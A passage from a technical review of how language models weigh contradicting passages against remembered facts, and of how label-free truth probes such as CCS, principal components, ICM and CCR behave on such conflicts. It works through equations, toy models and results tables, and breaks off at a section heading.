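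Their main purpose was to find a better way to settle conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. One copy of a model defends the passage, another argues against it without seeing it, and a third judges whether the passage is reasonable. If the judge rejects the passage, the system uses the answer from memory only when its confidence is at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to answer. On altered passages, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 9.0% to 29.7% and GPT-4o's from 42.3% to 54.5%. Because the method combines the debate with the confidence rule, these gains don't show how much confidence contributed.

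### Persuasion and susceptibility

A passage can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore defined two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The *persuasion score* of a passage c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

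Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a when the model has read the passage, and p(a | q) is the probability of that answer averaged over the possible passages. The score is zero if the passage makes no difference to this average. The *susceptibility score* of a question is its average persuasion score, with each passage weighted by its probability:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

Suppose two equally likely passages name different directors. If a model always repeats the name in the passage, each director has a probability of 1 after the passage that names them and an average probability of 0.5 over both passages. Each passage then has a persuasion score of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, and the question's susceptibility is also 0.69. If the model instead answers "Nolan" with certainty after either passage, the question's susceptibility is zero.

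Du and colleagues calculated these scores for Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, each with 100 real or invented subjects and 600 passages. They approximated each answer by its first token. They compared susceptibility with subject popularity in only one model. In that model, subjects that appeared more often in the training text had lower susceptibility, as did subjects with more connections in YAGO, a database of facts.

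This is mainly evidence about popularity, since both measures describe how familiar a subject should be, not how sure the model was. Susceptibility also measures low resistance imperfectly. In Pythia-6.9B, some questions on which the model often changed its answer had high susceptibility scores, and others had low ones. On yes-or-no questions, the typical score even rose with the share of answers the model kept.

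### Stated confidence against page views

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared confidence and popularity on the same questions. It tested eight models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately) on 200 PopQA questions, 100 about very popular subjects and 100 about very obscure ones. In the main condition, the conversation contained the model's earlier answer, followed by a source that contradicted it. The model then reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer.

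Confidence and page views each independently predicted whether a model followed the source on popular questions, but only confidence did on obscure ones. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of following the source by about 38%. Models that resisted on obscure questions had given an average confidence rating of 4.42, compared with 2.98 for those that followed the source.

The result for obscure questions fits the idea that a model can be confident in an isolated fact about a little-known subject. Models gave somewhat higher ratings on obscure questions they had originally answered correctly, but the correlation was only 0.13. Page views had no detectable relationship with these ratings, though all of the subjects had few page views, so any effect of popularity would have been hard to detect.

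A more serious problem is that the models gave their ratings after reading the contradicting source and reasoning about it, so the ratings don't measure how confident the models were beforehand. A model that was about to accept the source might have lowered its rating for that reason.

Confidence ratings can also change meaning with the instruction. Claude's ratings barely correlated with its decisions across all conditions (-0.02), but the correlation was strong (-0.59) on obscure questions when the document-only condition was left out. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to Claude confidently following documents when told to use its own knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger figure includes replies under that instruction. The document-only condition is a more likely cause, since the models nearly always followed the source there and their ratings described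 their confidence in the document. Leaving out the same condition and the popular questions also strengthened GPT-4o's correlation, from -0.23 to -0.73.

### Confident errors about obscure facts

A model isn't always unsure about obscure facts. Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their instruction-trained versions 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the instruction-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061.

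The tables are inconsistent on some of these totals. For Qwen3-8B, one implies a 35-fold increase and another a 10-fold increase. Even a 10-fold increase is large, and it means that post-training can make a model much more confident without making it correct.

On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month. Huang and colleagues ranked all the model's possible first tokens and found the position of the true answer's first token, to see whether the right answer was a close second. The table covers only confident errors.

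| Model | Questions | Median rank of the true answer | True answer ranked below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 6.3% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models retain some memory of common facts even when they confidently get them wrong, but often retain little or none of obscure ones. The comparison is suggestive, but they labeled TriviaQA as common knowledge without measuring its popularity, and its questions differ from PopQA's in style. A high rank for the true token can also be misleading. In Mistral-7B, the average gap between the winning token and the true one made the wrong token roughly 18,000 times as probable. Many of the tokens near the top were fragments of words, and a first token such as "John" could rank highly because many people have that name.

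Confident errors are also hard to detect by sampling. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well in the base models, with a score of 0.78 where 0.5 is guessing. In the instruction-trained models it scored 0.51, because they often repeated the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues had a more encouraging result with token probabilities. When the probability was above 0.95, more than 95% of answers concerned facts that the model almost always recalled correctly. But in Huang and colleagues' main results, about a quarter of the answers above 0.95 from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B were wrong. The two studies used different models and questions, so a probability of 0.95 evidently doesn't indicate the same reliability in every setting.

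Huang and colleagues did not give the models passages that contradicted their answers, so their results don't show whether confident errors resist correction. In ClashEval, Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 0.73 but got only 23% of them right. Even if every right answer had a probability of 1, its wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.65. Yet it kept only 4.1% of its wrong answers when the document was correct, compared with 20.8% of its right answers when the document was wrong. A fairly high probability is therefore not enough to make a model resist. The comparison isn't a clean test of confidence, though, because the false documents included absurd values that were easier to reject.

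### Changing the training text

All of these studies observe models that were already trained, and in them popular facts differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a subject of study. The researchers controlled how often each person appeared, and because the people were invented, real-world fame could not explain the results.

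They changed one feature of the training text at a time and then tested the models with passages that contradicted it.

| Training text | What the model did in a conflict |
|---|---|
| One description of each person per document | Kept its memory answer, because it never learned to use passages |
| Two consistent descriptions per document | Followed the passage, even when it was sure of its memory |
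| Two descriptions, with 1% of the details in the leading one altered | Came to favor memory as training continued |
| The same 1%, with some people appearing far more often than others | Favored memory for frequent people and the passage for rare ones |

The second row counts directly against the idea that confidence alone produces resistance. These models had learned the facts and assigned them high probabilities, but copying the earlier description had always worked in training, so nothing had discouraged them from relying on a passage.

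Altering 1% of the details made copying slightly unreliable. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model starts to favor memory once its recall is more accurate than copying. This would explain why frequency matters, since a model learns the details of frequent people well enough to pass that point, but not those of rare people. The result in the last row also depended on the rare people because, when everyone appeared equally often, the model gradually lost its ability to use passages. It then answered 31.5% of questions about new people correctly from a passage, compared with 84.0% when frequencies were unequal.

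They then sorted the facts by the model's confidence. When 1% of the details were altered, the model resisted contradicting passages more on facts it was more confident about. Without the altered details, resistance was low at every level of confidence, even though some people still appeared far more often than others. For rare people, the models could sometimes recall a detail correctly with no passage and still follow a passage that contradicted it.

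Later training can change how confidence relates to resistance. Pythia-6.9B kept its memory answer in 86.8% of conflicts before instruction training and 18.3% afterward, and Olmo-7B's rate fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. In Huang and colleagues' models, which were different, instruction training made answers more confident. Together, the results suggest that training can raise confidence and lower resistance at the same time. Confidence scores are therefore more useful for comparing facts within one model than for comparing different models or versions of the same model.

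### How much of popularity's effect passes through confidence?

Confidence *mediates* the effect of popularity if popularity raises confidence and confidence raises resistance. If popularity acted only through confidence, a popular fact and an obscure one that a model held with equal confidence would resist equally often.

The evidence best fits partial mediation, in which popularity makes a fact resist partly by raising the model's confidence. Kim and colleagues controlled how often each person appeared in the training text. The model was more confident about people who appeared more often, and facts about them resisted more. When the training text gave the model no reason to distrust passages, confidence stopped mattering and frequency did little to help memory, as we would expect if frequency works through confidence. But the researchers did not vary confidence separately from frequency,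 so they could not rule out that frequency also acts in another way.

On Jeripity Venkata's popular questions, page views still predicted resistance after accounting for the confidence ratings, which suggests that popularity has a remaining effect. But a coarse rating scale could produce the same result even if popularity had no direct effect. Suppose a model gives a rating of 5 both to answers it assigns 90% probability and to answers it assigns 99%. If the 99% answers are more often about very famous subjects, page views will still predict resistance among the answers rated 5, even if only confidence matters.

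Adjusting for GPT-4o's ratings could also hide part of any direct effect of popularity. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with page views but only 0.21 with whether the model had answered correctly from memory, so they partly reflected how famous the subject was. A better test would measure token probabilities before giving the model the passage, then compare popular and obscure facts that it can recall with similar confidence.

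Facts that change over time are harder to fit into this account. Models should be less confident about them, yet in the DynamicQA experiments, passages had less effect on the models' answers about these facts. If that result holds in models that answer more of the questions correctly from memory, low confidence doesn't always make a model's answers easier to change.

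## How do label-free methods choose what to read, and when would that produce a split?

A label-free method searches for a pattern that meets its criteria, and patterns other than truth can meet them. A passage that contradicts the model's memory adds two strong candidates, agreement with memory and agreement with the passage. Whether a readout follows the same one for popular and obscure facts depends on how the model represents the two answers and on the mix of questions researchers use to fit the readout.

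### Contrast-consistent search

Let φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) be the activations at the end of the "Yes" and "No" halves of a contrast pair, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ their averages over all the questions. CCS starts from the normalised activations:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

The probe gives each half a score:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + k)

Here θ is the list of weights, k is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and k to reduce a loss, averaged over all the questions:

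[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises inconsistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence and is small when at least one score is close to 0. Both are necessary. A probe that scores everything 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but the confidence term gives it a loss of 0.25. A probe that scores the "Yes" half 0.9 and the "No" half 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Its final score for "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85.

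The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If the two halves of every pair swapped scores, the loss would stay the same but every verdict would flip. Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires labels. They also proposed a label-free method that joins two statements the probe puts in opposite groups. One should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement, and the group it falls into is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate joined statements.

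### The first principal component

A simpler method keeps the contrast pairs and drops the loss. It subtracts one half's normalised activations from the other's:

d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)

Each question becomes a point d in the space of activations. The *first principal component* is the direction along which these points spread out most, defined as the direction w, of length 1, with the largest average value of (w · d)². The sign of w · d sorts the questions into two groups. Like CCS, the method does not determine which group means "Yes".

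This method does not use the idea that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, yet its average accuracy in the tests by Burns and colleagues was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. The two methods also tend to agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of their accuracy therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs. When a question appears with "Yes" and then with "No", most of the text stays the same, so whatever still differs after normalisation stands out.

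### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is *mutual predictability*. ICM records the log-probability the model gives to each example's label when shown all the other labelled examples, then adds these up. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "True". The number α sets the balance between the two terms and usually starts at 50.

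Mutual predictability alone has a trivial solution, because labels are easy to predict if they are all the same. The contradiction count rules this out. Suppose the set contains four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Each pair must have one "True" to avoid a contradiction. If the model has learned what "harmless" means, the labels are easiest to predict when the statements favoring honesty and correct code are both labeled "True". ICM can therefore use the model's grasp of the words to tell "True" from "False", which CCS cannot do.

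Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label most probable under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks, so later steps rarely accept a worse set.

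ICM does much better than CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ICM reached 90.9% accuracy, against 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. But ICM fails when nothing leads the model to single out the intended concept. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair, it did no better than guessing.

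On conflict items, labels that follow memory and labels that follow the passage can both be free of contradictions, so only predictability separates them. Suppose the model predicts passage-based labels with a probability of 0.95, since it can check each one against the text, and memory-based labels with a probability of 0.99 for popular facts and 0.6 for obscure ones. The memory-based set then scores higher only if more than about 92% of the facts are popular. Labels that followed memory for popular facts and the passage for obscure ones could score higher than either set, but only if the model could infer that mixed rule from the examples.

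### Many patterns satisfy the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot single out knowledge. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, a probe can score the "Yes" half h and the "No" half 1 − h. The two scores add to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero too. This holds whether h follows the correct answer, the passage answer or a coin toss.

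A split is also such a rule, since the loss is zero if h is the memory answer for popular facts and the passage answer for obscure ones. The proof shows that such scores would be optimal, but not that a linear probe can produce them from a real model's activations or that training would find them. In practice, both depend on which patterns are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the label-free methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The principal component and many of the CCS probes had sorted the prompts by the added word.

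A more realistic version added a character called Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt gave the review, then Alice's opinion, which was positive or negative at random. The readouts matched her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model also trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

This resembles a passage that asserts an answer, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. A readout that appears to follow a passage could similarly be matching names. If the passage gives David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, the readout would only need to detect whether the question contains the same name.

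Another of their experiments comes closer to a split. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and half the texts were about companies. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answered wrongly on companies for that reason but correctly on other topics. It did not give her opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on companies but were accurate on the other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

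A single linear probe can therefore follow different sources for different groups of questions. In this case, though, the prompt described the exception, whereas a split by popularity would have to come from differences in how the model represents familiar and unfamiliar facts. The principal component stayed accurate on the company texts, so the choice of method can determine whether a split appears.

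### Salient features, imbalanced sets and impossible tasks

In a February 2026 paper, Canavan and colleagues tested whether these problems also arise in more realistic data. They compared CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They also included probes trained on easy labelled questions in the hope that they would work on harder ones.

The first problem is salience, or how strongly a feature stands out in the activations. The prompts showed two solutions to a school maths problem, one of them correct. When the prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The professor's answer works much like a contradicting passage,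 since it is a claim that is sometimes false. These readouts therefore didn't simply follow what the model could work out for itself.

Clearer instructions may not solve the problem. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' verdicts matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness. The researchers also tried normalising separate clusters of activations, a remedy proposed in an earlier study, but it made little difference on the maths problems with the professor's answer.

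The second problem is imbalance. CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation, so if "Yes" is always the right answer, the subtraction should remove much of the information about truth. CCS and the principal component did significantly worse on the maths problems when every solution in the training set was correct. But they did as well as or better than usual when every solution was wrong, even though the same reasoning predicts a failure there too. The effect of imbalance is therefore hard to predict from the algebra alone.

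The third problem arises with questions that the model cannot answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. To test this, they measured what share of the total variation in scores came from variation among the maths scores. The share is 50% if both kinds of statement get the same spread of scores, and approaches 100% if the opinions all get middling scores. It was below 60% for every method that had no labels for the task itself.

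Many obscure facts are impossible questions in this sense, because the model has no memory answer. A readout may still give a confident result, and if the prompt contains a passage, it could easily follow the passage's answer. This would look like a split even if the readout followed memory whenever the model had a memory answer. CCS also failed on the mixed data by separating maths from politics. If popular and obscure questions differ in wording or subject, a readout could separate them by that difference without following either memory or the passage.

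### A toy model of the two answers

A small calculation shows when these methods would produce a split. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Let y be +1 if the model's memory favours "Yes" and −1 if it favours "No". Let c be the same for the passage. Suppose the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is

d = a·y·u + b·c·v

where u and v are directions at right angles. The memory signal lies along u with strength a, and the passage signal lies along v with strength b. Let a be 3 for popular facts and 0.5 for obscure ones, and let b be 1.5 for both. "Yes" and "No" are equally common as memory answers, so normalisation changes nothing. A readout takes one direction w and gives the verdict "Yes" if w · d is positive.

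**When every passage contradicts memory**, c = −y, so either answer determines the other. If half the facts are popular, the principal component is about 0.84u − 0.54v, which gives popular items a score of 3.33y and obscure ones 1.23y. Both scores have the sign of y, so the readout follows memory for every item. The component's sign is arbitrary, and reversing it makes the same probe follow the passage for every item, so there is no split between popular and obscure facts.

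The usual way of choosing the sign, which is to pick the one with the higher accuracy, is therefore risky. If the memory answers are correct and all the passages are false, the researchers' choice of sign, not the model, would make the readout appear to follow memory.

**Half the passages agree with memory.** Now y and c are unrelated. The spread along u is the average of a², and the spread along v is b² = 2.25. The principal component is whichever direction has the larger spread. If a share s of the facts is popular, it is u when

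9s + 0.25(1 − s) > 2.25

This holds when s is above about 23%. A readout fitted only to popular facts follows memory, since 9 is more than 2.25, while one fitted only to obscure facts follows the passage, since 0.25 is less than 2.25. Comparing the two would seem to show a split, although each readout follows only one source. A single readout fitted to all the facts follows memory for every fact if more than about 23% of them are popular, and the passage for every fact if fewer are.

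CCS can choose a direction other than the principal component from the same data. Making a confident score more confident lowers the CCS loss only slightly, so the large values for popular facts have less influence. With equal numbers of popular and obscure facts and weights of length 1, the loss is lower along the passage direction v (about 0.103) than along the principal component u (about 0.113).

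**Suppose the model instead merges the two signals** into one feature, a·y + b·c. When the passage contradicts memory, this equals (a − b)y. For popular facts it is +1.5y, so the readout follows memory, and for obscure facts it is −1y, so the readout follows the passage. A single probe now produces the split because the model has already weighted and combined the two answers. Items on which memory and the passage agree can determine the probe's sign.

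**Most passages agree with memory.** A split can also occur without a merged feature. In the example with separate directions and equal numbers of popular and obscure facts, suppose three quarters of the passages agree with memory. The two signals then usually point to the same answer, so the principal component combines them, at about 0.91u + 0.41v. On the remaining conflict items, it scores popular facts +2.13y and obscure ones −0.15y, so it follows memory for popular facts and, weakly, the passage for obscure ones. With these signal strengths, a split appears once about two thirds of the passages agree with memory.

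In this example the probe merges the signals, although the model represents them separately. This matters for ordinary documents, which probably agree with a model's memory more often than they contradict it.

| Signals in the model | Facts and passages used for fitting | Popular conflict items | Obscure conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Half popular, all passages conflict | Same source as obscure items | Same source as popular items |
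| Separate | All popular, half the passages agree | Memory | Not in the fit |
| Separate | All obscure, half the passages agree | Not in the fit | Passage |
| Separate | Half popular, half the passages agree | Memory | Memory |
| Separate | Half popular, three quarters agree | Memory | Passage |
| Merged | Half popular, half the passages agree | Memory | Passage |

The table gives the principal component's results, with the sign set by items on which the two sources agree, wherever there are any.

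Imbalance can also create a false split. Suppose every question names the true director, so that memory always favours "Yes", and every passage names someone else. Then y is always +1 and c is always −1. With equal numbers of popular and obscure facts, normalisation subtracts the average memory strength of 1.75 and removes the passage signal, leaving +1.25 for popular facts and −1.25 for obscure ones. With one choice of sign, the readout gives "Yes" for *The Dark Knight* and "No" for *Supercock*, as the split hypothesis predicts, but it detects only memory strength. Asking about the false directors as often as the true ones would balance y and remove this error.

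### Does the model keep the signals apart?

Experiments on models' internals suggest that the two answers come from at least partly separate sources. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, asked two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, questions about capitals and put a false sentence before each question. They used only capitals that the model could already recall. Some attention heads in the middle and later layers mainly contributed the remembered capital, and others mainly contributed the one in the sentence. The model then combined the two contributions at the last word of the prompt, where it forms its answer.

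Disabling selected heads changed the models' answers as this account predicts. Across eight models, Jin and colleagues raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7% by disabling one set of heads, and the share of passage answers from 50.3% to 88.8% by disabling another. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers on other subjects, such as official languages. The single head that Yu and colleagues had adjusted in Pythia did not generalise in this way.

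Later work found a less clear division between memory heads and context heads. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared short false sentences with fluent false paragraphs in Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They picked out four heads and found that, when the passage was a single sentence, removing any one of them made the passage answer 11 to 18 percentage points more likely. When the passage was a paragraph, removing two of the same heads made that answer 13 and 17 points less likely. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads can contribute to both memory and context at once, depending on the input. They also showed mathematically, in a simplified setting, that ordinary training encourages such heads.

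A shared head can write the memory answer along one direction and the passage answer along another, so a probe could still tell them apart. However, the reversal suggests that the strengths of the two signals, and perhaps their directions, change with the style of the passage. A probe fitted on single sentences might therefore read something different in a paragraph.

Earlier work described the conflict between memory and context with a single direction. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) extends that work by separating the two in a two-dimensional space. The single direction could act as a switch between two separate signals, so it does not prove that the signals are merged either. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) found two sets of directions that carry recalled facts in the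 small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, only one of which is tied to the words the model is currently reading. Memory alone may therefore need more than the toy model's single direction u.

Depth in the network probably matters as well. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities and compared the remembered capital with the false one. In every model family, one capital became clearly more probable than the other only in the second half of the layers. This result roughly locates the change, but it doesn't show whether the signals have merged, because the difference between the two log-probabilities would look the same either way.

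A result from Burns and colleagues also suggests that later activations are closer to what the model is about to write. One of their models, UnifiedQA, has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer. When the prompt began with wrong answers, CCS kept its accuracy in the encoder, but in the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

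Evidence from the last layer is weaker. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied "entropy neurons", which change how spread out a model's word probabilities are without much affecting their order. They switched off 12 of these in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and it copied from the prompt more often. Only 0.4% of memory answers changed to the passage answer, compared with 0.2% when they switched off random neurons. Among replies that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to the passage answer, compared with 0.3%. These neurons slightly restrain copying, but they can't explain much of how a model settles a conflict.

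Together, these experiments suggest that the middle layers carry separate signals for memory and the passage, which the model combines later. If so, a probe on a late layer would be more likely than one on a middle layer to read the combined signal, and so to split. This is still an inference, because most of the experiments asked models to complete a fact, such as naming a capital, whereas a contrast pair asks the model to judge a proposed answer. Two capitals can easily occupy different directions because they are different words, but when the model judges a "Yes" or "No", memory and the passage may both act on the same feature.

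## What do truth readouts report when a passage contradicts the model's memory?

When a passage contradicts the model's memory, truth readouts usually score the remembered answer lower, but often do not clearly indicate either answer. The relevant experiments had other purposes, and most used readouts fitted with labels. The experiment closest to this case put the false answer in a user's message instead of a passage.

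### Denying a fact the model probably knows

Schouten and colleagues tested probes on EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions with facts that support the answers. One question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The prompt states a supporting fact, "December is during the winter for New York", and marks it as correct or incorrect. It then proposes one of the two answers, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that sentence.

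The supporting facts are true, so marking one as incorrect contradicts what a model probably learned in training. This is a weaker challenge than a conflict item, because it removes a reason to answer "December" without giving June as the answer.

The researchers compared four probes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and on two versions of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Logistic regression and mass-mean probing used true/false labels. Mass-mean probing takes the direction from the average activation of false statements to the average of true ones. CCS and a new variant, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), used no labels.

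They added CCR because CCS gave different results from different random starting weights. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found the same problem when it ran CCS from 30 starting points on each of nine datasets. CCR looks for a direction θ, of length 1, along which the two halves of a contrast pair are mirror images. It minimises the average of

‖x⁺ − Px⁻‖², where P = I − 2θθᵀ

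Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two halves, and P reflects a point by reversing its component along θ. Expanding the square gives ‖x⁺ − x⁻‖² + 4(θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻). The first term does not depend on θ, so CCR picks the direction that makes the average product of the two scores as negative as possible. The two scores then tend to have opposite signs and lie far from zero, which is roughly what the two terms of the CCS loss require. This problem normally has one best direction, apart from its sign, and after 1,000 training steps all 30 CCR probes had the same accuracy.

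### Two ways to treat an assertion

Let p(h) be the probe's score for a proposed answer h with no supporting fact in the prompt. Let p(h; q⁺) be the score after a fact marked correct, and p(h; q⁻) the score after the same fact marked incorrect. The *premise effect* is the change that the affirmed fact produces:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Two error scores then compare the denied fact with the affirmed one:

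E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E3 is low if the readout follows the prompt's assertions, because denying a fact should then never move the score in the same direction as affirming it. E4 is low if the readout reflects the model's own view of the fact, because labeling the fact "correct" or "incorrect" should then make no difference. For example, suppose an answer scores 0.5 with no fact and 0.8 after the affirmed fact. After the denied fact, it should score no higher than 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

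| Score after the denied fact | E3 | E4 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.67 | The denial counts against the answer |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | The denied fact has no effect |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | In between |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | The denial makes no difference |

The two errors always add up to at least 1, so a readout cannot do well on both. A low E4 is also ambiguous, because the model may have judged the fact for itself or overlooked the word "incorrect", as the smallest Pythia model apparently did with "not".

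The next table gives each probe's average score for right answers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the layer where that probe was most accurate. The researchers fitted every probe twice, once on prompts with no supporting facts and once on prompts with facts marked correct.

| Probe | Labels | Fitted with facts in the prompt | Fact affirmed | Fact denied | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
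| CCS | No | No | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CCR | No | No | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Mass-mean | Yes | No | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| CCS | No | Yes | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| CCR | No | Yes | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Mass-mean | Yes | Yes | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

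When the fitting prompts included facts, all four probes behaved alike, so labels made little difference. The probes largely scored assertions as true, and when a passage falsely denied the right answer, they scored that answer near the midpoint between true and false. A readout that followed memory would have kept scoring that answer as true.

However, these readouts may have reflected little of the model's memory even without a fact in the prompt. An E4 of about 1.2 with an E3 near zero means that denying a fact moved the score about a fifth as far as affirming it, in the opposite direction. Combined with the average scores, this implies that right answers scored only about 0.6 when the prompt contained no fact. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with ratios calculated item by item, but it suggests that the probes favored the right answers only weakly.

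When the fitting prompts contained no facts, the two label-free probes hardly responded to either version of a fact. They were also much less accurate than the labelled probes when the prompt affirmed the fact. CCS was 71% accurate and CCR 63%, compared with 93% for logistic regression. CCR did far better in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where its accuracy was 94% and its average score was 0.71 after an affirmed fact and 0.55 after a denied one.

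The researchers replaced each letter of the supporting facts with a random one. When the probe was fitted on prompts without facts, this nonsense shifted the 7-billion-parameter model's CCR scores as much as the real facts had. Including facts in those prompts cut this to a little over half. So some of the change that a contradicting passage causes in a readout may come from adding any text at all.

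Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both better than chance and insensitive to the supporting facts in the prompt. Even probes fitted without such facts responded to them. Their results therefore don't identify a layer that holds the model's memory unaffected by the prompt.

Instruction training seems to make readouts depend more on context. In the later layers of the instruction-trained OLMo, the scores depended much more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a fact than they did in the version trained only to predict text. The researchers suggest this is because instruction training rewards a model for treating what it has been told as true.

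They also shifted the larger Llama 2's activations for an affirmed fact towards "false" along a probe's direction, without changing the text. Scores fell by up to about 10 percentage points for answers that the fact supported and rose for answers it contradicted. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it combines a fact with a later answer. The effect was larger for CCR and mass-mean probing than for logistic regression.

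### School science and unseen pictures

The second dataset, SNLI, has captions that people wrote for photographs. The prompt contains an instruction to imagine a picture, then a caption such as "Four children are playing in some water" marked as correct or incorrect, and then a second statement such as "The children are wet". The model has no picture, so it cannot have a memory of whether the caption fits.

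The readouts took assertions at face value less on SNLI than on EntailmentBank. If they followed memory where the model has one and the prompt where it doesn't, they should have done the opposite. For the four probes fitted with premises on the smaller Llama 2, E3 was between 0.47 and 0.68 on SNLI, compared with 0.08 or less on EntailmentBank, and E4 was between 0.35 and 0.60, compared with 1.16 or more. When the prompt marked the SNLI caption as incorrect, the statement that followed from it still scored 0.68 with CCR and 0.79 with CCS.

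This is weak evidence against a split, because the datasets differ in much more than memory:

- A caption can be incorrect in one detail. If five children are playing in the water instead of four, the caption is wrong but the children are still wet. Denying a caption therefore gives less reason to reject the second statement than denying a scientific fact does.
- The low E4 cannot come from the model's own view of the caption, since it has nothing to base one on. The probes may have been responding to related words, such as "water" and "wet", whatever the prompt said about the caption.
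- It is often possible to guess the right label in SNLI from the second statement alone, because of patterns in how people wrote the statements. Logistic regression fitted without captions raised its average score for supported statements more when the caption was denied (0.75) than when it was affirmed (0.67), which suggests that it had partly learned such patterns.
- The science prompts offer two possible answers and often several supporting facts, while the picture prompts have one caption and no alternatives.

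A fairer comparison would keep the format and the kind of fact fixed and change only how well the model knows it.

### How far the truth direction turns

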